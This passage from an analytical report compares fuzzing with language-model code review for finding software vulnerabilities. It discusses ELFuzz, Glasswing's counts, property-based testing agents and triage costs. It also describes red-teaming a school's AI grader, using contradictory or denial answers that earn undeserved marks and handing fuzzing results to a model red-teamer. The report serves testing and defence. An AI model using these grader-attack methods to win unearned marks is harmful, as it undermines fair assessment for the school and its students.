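The total of 14,090 is a vendor's count for unnamed projects, confirmed only by NOVA's own validation process. The findings are also very unevenly distributed, with over half coming from four of the six groups of projects, which together contained fewer than 100 projects. NOVA reported 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in a package it depends on, but only 1,280 flaws in the packages themselves. If the total includes those 4,141 cases, 29% of it consists of repeated exposure to the same flaws.

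Public records from another large project show how much such a total can shrink. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving security researchers access to its models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in its public ledger. Of the findings in the ledger, Garrity counted 5,276 as validated and distinct, and 217 as publicly fixed.

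Counting only the findings that developers had fixed, as in the V8 comparison, would give a total of 217. That standard is too strict, because most of the validated findings were still waiting for a fix, and Anthropic says it has too few people to check the rest quickly. But many of the unchecked findings may be wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the reports he received, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

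Serious bugs that don't cause crashes exist regardless of vendors' totals. In its logic-bug study, Anthropic also used code review to look for bugs in current software. According to Help Net Security, it found a flaw that could let Caliptra, a security component for computer chips, run firmware without verifying it.

### What earlier fuzzing had already removed

Most of these projects had been fuzzed for years before language models examined them, so the bugs left for the models to find were ones that fuzzers had missed. This makes fuzzing look weaker than it is.

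Suppose a new program contains 100 bugs. Both tools can find 60 of them, only the fuzzer can find another 20, and only the model can find the remaining 20, so the two tools are equally good. Developers run the fuzzer for several years and fix the 80 bugs it finds. When they then add the model, it finds the remaining 20 bugs, while the fuzzer finds nothing new. That year's results alone would make the model look better. If developers had used the model first and added the fuzzer later, the fuzzer would have found 20 bugs that year and the model none.

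The fuzzer AFL was quite effective at finding bugs in SQLite in 2015, but Google Project Zero suggests that it had since reached "a natural saturation point". BigSleep then found a bug in SQLite, which shows that at least one remained, but not how many of the earlier bugs BigSleep could have found. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) describes flaws that an AI system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, after millions of processor-hours of fuzzing. One of the twelve flaws came from OpenSSL's predecessor, written in the 1990s.

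Carlini and colleagues deliberately included some of the most heavily tested projects. In two of their three examples, Claude began by fuzzing the code and found nothing. It succeeded only after reading one project's change history and searching the other for commonly misused functions. On less tested software, the initial fuzzing might have been enough.

A fuzzer can stop finding bugs for reasons other than saturation. In Team Atlanta's Java benchmark, Jazzer stopped at 8 of the 54 vulnerabilities even with far more computing power. So some of the models' lead in production software probably reflects a real difference in ability, but the field records can't show how much.

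The V8 comparison is least affected by this problem, because both tools concentrate on newly added code, and there they performed about equally well. Some of the problem remains, because Fuzzilli usually reaches new code several hours before BigSleep and V8's developers already test their changes thoroughly. Fuzzilli also reflects years of work on one type of program, so an ordinary fuzzer might do worse on new code. In software that nobody has fuzzed, a fuzzer would still have all the easy bugs to find. A model might find most of them too, but none of these records shows how many, or at what cost.

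## What practitioners report about ordering and joining the stages

Teams that combine mechanical testing with language models usually run the mechanical tools first, run both together, or have a model write the tools that a plain program then runs. Practitioners have published plenty of advice on these arrangements and some counts of the bugs they found. No one appears to have run an experiment that tried the same two stages in both orders.

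### Mechanical tools first

Security guides often recommend starting with simple tools. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's 2026 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has a chapter titled "Do simple things first" just before chapters on the limits of AI-written fixes and on structured workflows. *Vulnerability Research*, a guide from the software company Software Mansion, recommends starting with methods that are "deterministic and cheap" and then using a model to look for what they missed.

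Software Mansion's examples include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and checks for vulnerable packages, but not fuzzing. A package check takes one command, while fuzzing needs patterns and oracles that someone has to write, so the advice applies best to teams that already have them.

GitHub has tried this order with static analysis. Its tools flagged suspicious code, a language model sorted the alerts, and the team found about 30 real vulnerabilities. A model can therefore make good use of a noisy tool's output. The count doesn't show how many of these vulnerabilities the model would have found by reading the code without the alerts.

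Mechanical testing is most useful on an untested system, where runs that need few resources can expose the common failures. The main objection is that the tools may target the wrong kind of failure. In the NOVA survey, only 8% of findings were of types that suit fuzzers. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli explains that his team first used its agents to look for faulty permission checks. Models are good at detecting when one part of a web service lacks a check that similar parts have. A pattern could also test for this by sending every request as a user without permission and checking for a refusal, but a fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss it.

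### What the first stage hands over

The order matters little if the red-teamer never sees the first stage's results. For the school's grader, the hand-over might look like this:

```
known failures   contradiction pattern: 60 of 500 runs
                 shortest example: the ice answer, 2 marks in 10 of 10 replays
near misses      contradictory answers that got 1 mark: 310 of 500 runs
never tested     denials, other languages, answers longer than a page
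checked rules    12 expectations, with 20 verdicts for each read by a teacher
```

With a list of known failures, the red-teamer can avoid finding them again. Suppose the grader has ten failures that the red-teamer is equally likely to find, and pattern fuzzing has already found six. Without the list, six in ten of the red-teamer's early successes would be repeats. If the list lets it avoid those six, the same number of successes yields 2.5 times as many new failures. The gain is smaller if the red-teamer recognises a repeat only after finding it, because the list then saves only the work of reporting and sorting it.

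The red-teamer can start from near misses, as Gondar's exploitation agent did. For example, a contradictory answer that got 1 mark might get 2 after a small change.

The red-teamer can use the record of what the patterns never tested to find places where even a simple attempt might succeed. For ordinary software, a coverage report can supply part of this record. GitHub's agents make a broader record before they look for bugs, listing the program's components, entry points and user actions, and usually the purpose of each. Stöckli gives the example of a function that runs system commands, which may be what its developers intended. The function is an exploitable vulnerability only if running commands is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach it. The school's 12 expectations give the red-teamer a similar description of what the grader should do.

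Someone should check the oracle before passing the failures it flags to the red-teamer. In the earlier example of a 2% false-alarm rate, about two of every three flagged runs were false alarms, and a red-teamer that accepted them all would spend much of its time explaining failures that never happened. OpenHack, an open-source set of agents from the security firm Hadrian, deals with this by treating scanner results only as hints. According to Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026), it can take in results from Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, but an agent must prove or reject each suspected vulnerability. A separate agent then decides which of the proven ones become final findings.

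A detailed hand-over could also narrow the search. A red-teamer that starts with 60 contradictions may well try another before it tries a denial. Stöckli says that too much prompting can limit a model's creativity, so GitHub tests prompts against each other and drops instructions that bring no visible benefit. His remark concerns audit instructions, and a list of fuzzer failures may have a different effect.

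One precaution is to pass the fuzzing results to only some of the red-team sessions. This need not require extra sessions, because one is rarely enough anyway. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare reports that one run of its model-based code audit found only about half the bugs that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones.

### Switching back and forth, or running together

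Driller, a tool from 2016, is an early example of switching. It ran a fuzzer until the fuzzer stalled, then called a symbolic execution engine to calculate an input that would get past the obstacle. For example, if a program compares four bytes with "bad!" in a single step, a fuzzer has to guess them all at once, whereas a solver can work them out from the comparison. Calling the solver only after a stall avoids using it on conditions that the fuzzer can satisfy with little computation. Böhme and Paul's switching rule follows the same reasoning.

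More recent systems run several tools at once. OpenSSF hosts OSS-CRS, which runs several automated bug-finding systems on the same software and sets separate limits on processor use and language-model spending for each. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 vulnerabilities. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a clear trend towards combining language-model agents with fuzzers and static analysis. The trend shows that engineers expect the combination to work, and Team Atlanta's results show that it can, but this evidence doesn't establish that running the tools together works better than running them in turn.

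The best argument for running the fuzzer and the red-teamer together is that neither can trigger some bugs alone. In Gondar's benchmark, seven bugs needed both the agents' inputs and Jazzer's mutations. Sharing results could also help test the grader. When the red-teamer discovers that the grader accepts one denial, a program can try 200 variations of that sentence for about 20 cents, and the red-teamer can use the results to work out which words matter.

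The main drawback of a combined run is that it is hard to repeat. Once a model supplies inputs during the run, a random seed no longer reproduces the tests, so the log has to record every input from the model and when it arrived. If the next version of the grader fails more often, the testers can't easily tell whether the grader got worse or the red-teaming model produced more effective inputs. They can avoid this problem by also running the fixed patterns separately on every version.

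### Models that write the tests

Practitioners can also use a language model before testing begins. Much of the effort in fuzzing goes into writing the generator, and complicated inputs can make that effort very large. Csmith, which generates test programs for C compilers, has about 80,000 lines of code.

Google began by using a language model for a smaller part of the work, writing the harnesses that OSS-Fuzz needs. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes a year and a half of development. By then the model could draft a harness and fix compilation errors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Security Vulnerabilities*. Google was still working on getting it to fix errors that appeared during a run and sort the resulting crashes.

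In *ELFUZZ*, Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025) had a model write the whole generator. ELFuzz starts with a program that produces random text and improves it over 50 rounds. In each round, a fairly small model, CodeLlama 13B, makes 200 altered versions. The model may rewrite a few lines, finish a program that ELFuzz has cut short, or join the beginning of one generator to the end of another. ELFuzz runs each version briefly, records which parts of the target's code it reaches, and keeps ten for the next round.

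ELFuzz chooses the ten generators that together reach the most code. If one generator reaches lines 1 to 100 of the target, another reaches lines 1 to 95, and a third reaches only lines 101 to 140, keeping the two with the highest individual coverage would cover only 100 lines. Keeping the first and third would cover 140. The researchers found that this way of comparing generators contributed more to ELFuzz's results than any other component.

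The ELFuzz paper tests its method on seven programs, including the database SQLite and the standard Python interpreter. Each generator in the comparison ran for 10 minutes, and then an ordinary mutation fuzzer used its output as seed inputs for 24 hours, repeated ten times. ELFuzz's inputs led to as much as 434.8% more coverage than those of the next best method and triggered up to 216.7% more artificially injected bugs. These are the largest gains, so the typical advantage was smaller.

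The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to write the generator. For the Python interpreter, ELFuzz took 55.5 hours on a machine with a powerful graphics chip, while two older automatic methods took about 7 and 1.5 hours without one. A team writes the generator only once per target, so this time matters less if the team then fuzzes the program for months.

The researchers also ran ELFuzz's inputs and the mutation fuzzer on cvc5, which solves logical formulas, for 14 days with 30 copies in parallel, or about 10,000 core-hours. They found five previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable. At the cloud prices in Team Atlanta's Java benchmark, roughly 5 cents per core-hour, the fuzzing would cost about $500, or $100 per bug.

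SeedAIchemy, another system from 2025, uses language models to collect seed inputs rather than to write a generator. Fuzzing with its seeds did significantly better than fuzzing with a naive collection, and about as well as with a manually curated one, so a model can take over much of the manual work of collecting seeds.

To use ELFuzz on the grader, a team would have to replace code coverage with another score, such as the number of distinct kinds of failure each generator exposes.

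### An agent that writes properties

A model can also write the oracle. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that reads a Python package's code and documentation, works out rules the code should obey, and writes them as Hypothesis tests. One rule was that splitting a dictionary into pieces and rejoining them should give back the original. The function kept returning the first piece, so the test failed and exposed the bug.

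After running each test, the agent considers whether a failure means the code or the test is wrong, and whether a passing test could have failed at all. In one case, it noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. After it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a real bug.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.1 to run the agent on more than 100 popular packages and got 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 by hand and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. They then wrote a 15-point scoring guide based on this review and had the model score every report. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were worth reporting.

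In later work, with a newer model and ten packages, expert review took about an hour per bug. At that rate, testers would spend about three hours per report worth sending if they read unranked reports (1/0.32), and about an hour and a quarter if they read only the top-scoring ones (1/0.81). Ranking takes very little effort by comparison, but reports of any good bugs with low scores go unread.

This arrangement works best when the rules are clear from the code and a team will run the tests many times. Its weakness is that if the model misunderstands a rule, the mistake becomes part of the test. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the dates came from a different calendar. A generator with the wrong rule can produce thousands of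 false alarms, compared with one bad report from a red-teamer with the same misunderstanding.

The school could have a model draft its patterns and ask a teacher to check the 12 expectations, which is much less work than checking 6,000 verdicts. The teacher would also need to look for types of answer missing from the draft, which are harder to spot than an incorrect rule.

### A test of the order itself

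Team Atlanta's experiments with parts of Gondar switched off come closest to testing how the stages are arranged, but they varied which tools were present, and the complete system always ran its tools together. ELFuzz and SeedAIchemy compared sources of fuzzing inputs rather than different orders of the stages. GitHub and OSS-CRS reported totals, but neither has a comparable result from another order.

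The school could easily run a direct test. It would run the patterns once, give the hand-over to half of the red-team sessions, and count the confirmed failures in each half that the patterns had not already found. Sessions without the hand-over would be in the same position as sessions run before the patterns.

Sample size would be the main difficulty. Suppose the hand-over raises the chance of finding a new failure from 10% to 25% per session, the same 2.5-fold gain as before. With 20 sessions in each group, the school would expect two successes without the hand-over and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, it would expect 10 and 25, which would probably be enough to detect the effect. All 200 sessions would cost $100 at 50 cents each, and a person would still have to sort the results.

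### The cost of sorting the results

Sorting findings often takes more work than testing. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure, divides the work into finding vulnerabilities, sorting them, releasing fixes and getting users to install them. It reports that many projects are already stuck at the sorting step. Google had the same trouble before models found many bugs directly. Its *Scaling security with AI* (2024) calls sorting and fixing bugs a significant manual burden on maintainers.

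The encryption library OpenSSL reports that its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and has since received as many as 70 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* adds that just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The other reports took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because showing that a fault can't be exploited is often harder than showing that it can.

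Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) estimate in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a report. If that holds for OpenSSL, evaluating 400 reports would take 400 to 3,200 hours. That is roughly 9 to 74 hours per published vulnerability, or about $465 to $3,700 at $50 an hour. Computing and model fees for Gondar's cheapest configuration were $5 per exploited vulnerability, so a modest change in the share of useless reports could matter far more than the price of the tests.

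Better models have reduced false alarms, but duplicates remain. Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 serious findings from an early version of its free scanner for open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met the company's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. OpenSSL's rate of roughly one in ten is not directly comparable, because it counts only reports that led to a published vulnerability.

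Duplicate findings increase when many people use the same models on the same code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in May 2026 that this had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Checking each new finding against the list of known failures would remove some duplicates before they reached a maintainer.

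Mechanical tests also produce duplicates. If 240 of the school's 6,000 runs fail and a teacher spends two minutes on each failure, sorting takes eight hours and costs $400, compared with $6 for the runs. If shrinking the failures first shows that they fall into 12 groups, reading three examples from each takes 72 minutes and costs $60. That is still ten times the cost of the runs, and the teacher may miss an unusual failure in a large group.

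When Cloudflare sorts findings, it starts with the check that needs the least compute. Plain code confirms that each report has the right format and refers to lines and functions that exist. A model then tries to disprove the report, and a different model judges the remaining reports in a later stage. Cloudflare advises other teams to add a separate agent for removing duplicates only when they have too many duplicates to handle.

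Teams also differ in who sorts the findings. GitHub's researchers check every report themselves before they contact a maintainer, and they include a demonstration of the fault. Stöckli believes that these steps, along with the researchers' help in fixing the problem, contribute to a 95% fix rate. Anthropic's scanner sends its findings without human review, but only to projects that have signed up. This is faster, but it leaves the sorting to the maintainers. A team testing its own system has to do the sorting itself in either case.

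Aniszczyk and colleagues ask people who report a vulnerability to include a test case that maintainers can add to their existing tests, so that the bug does not return unnoticed. Such a test case is a known-failure probe, and it lets the mechanical stage check for a failure that a model or person found.

A single probe is a weak check on a repair. Wheeler cites a review in which 86% of AI-written patches blocked the supplied exploit, and warns that blocking one exploit is not a complete repair. PatchBench, a set of 213 repair tasks, also checks that the underlying fault is gone and that the program still works. The best agent completed only 59% of the tasks. These results are another reason to rerun the whole pattern with new seeds after a repair, as in the example of the ice answer.
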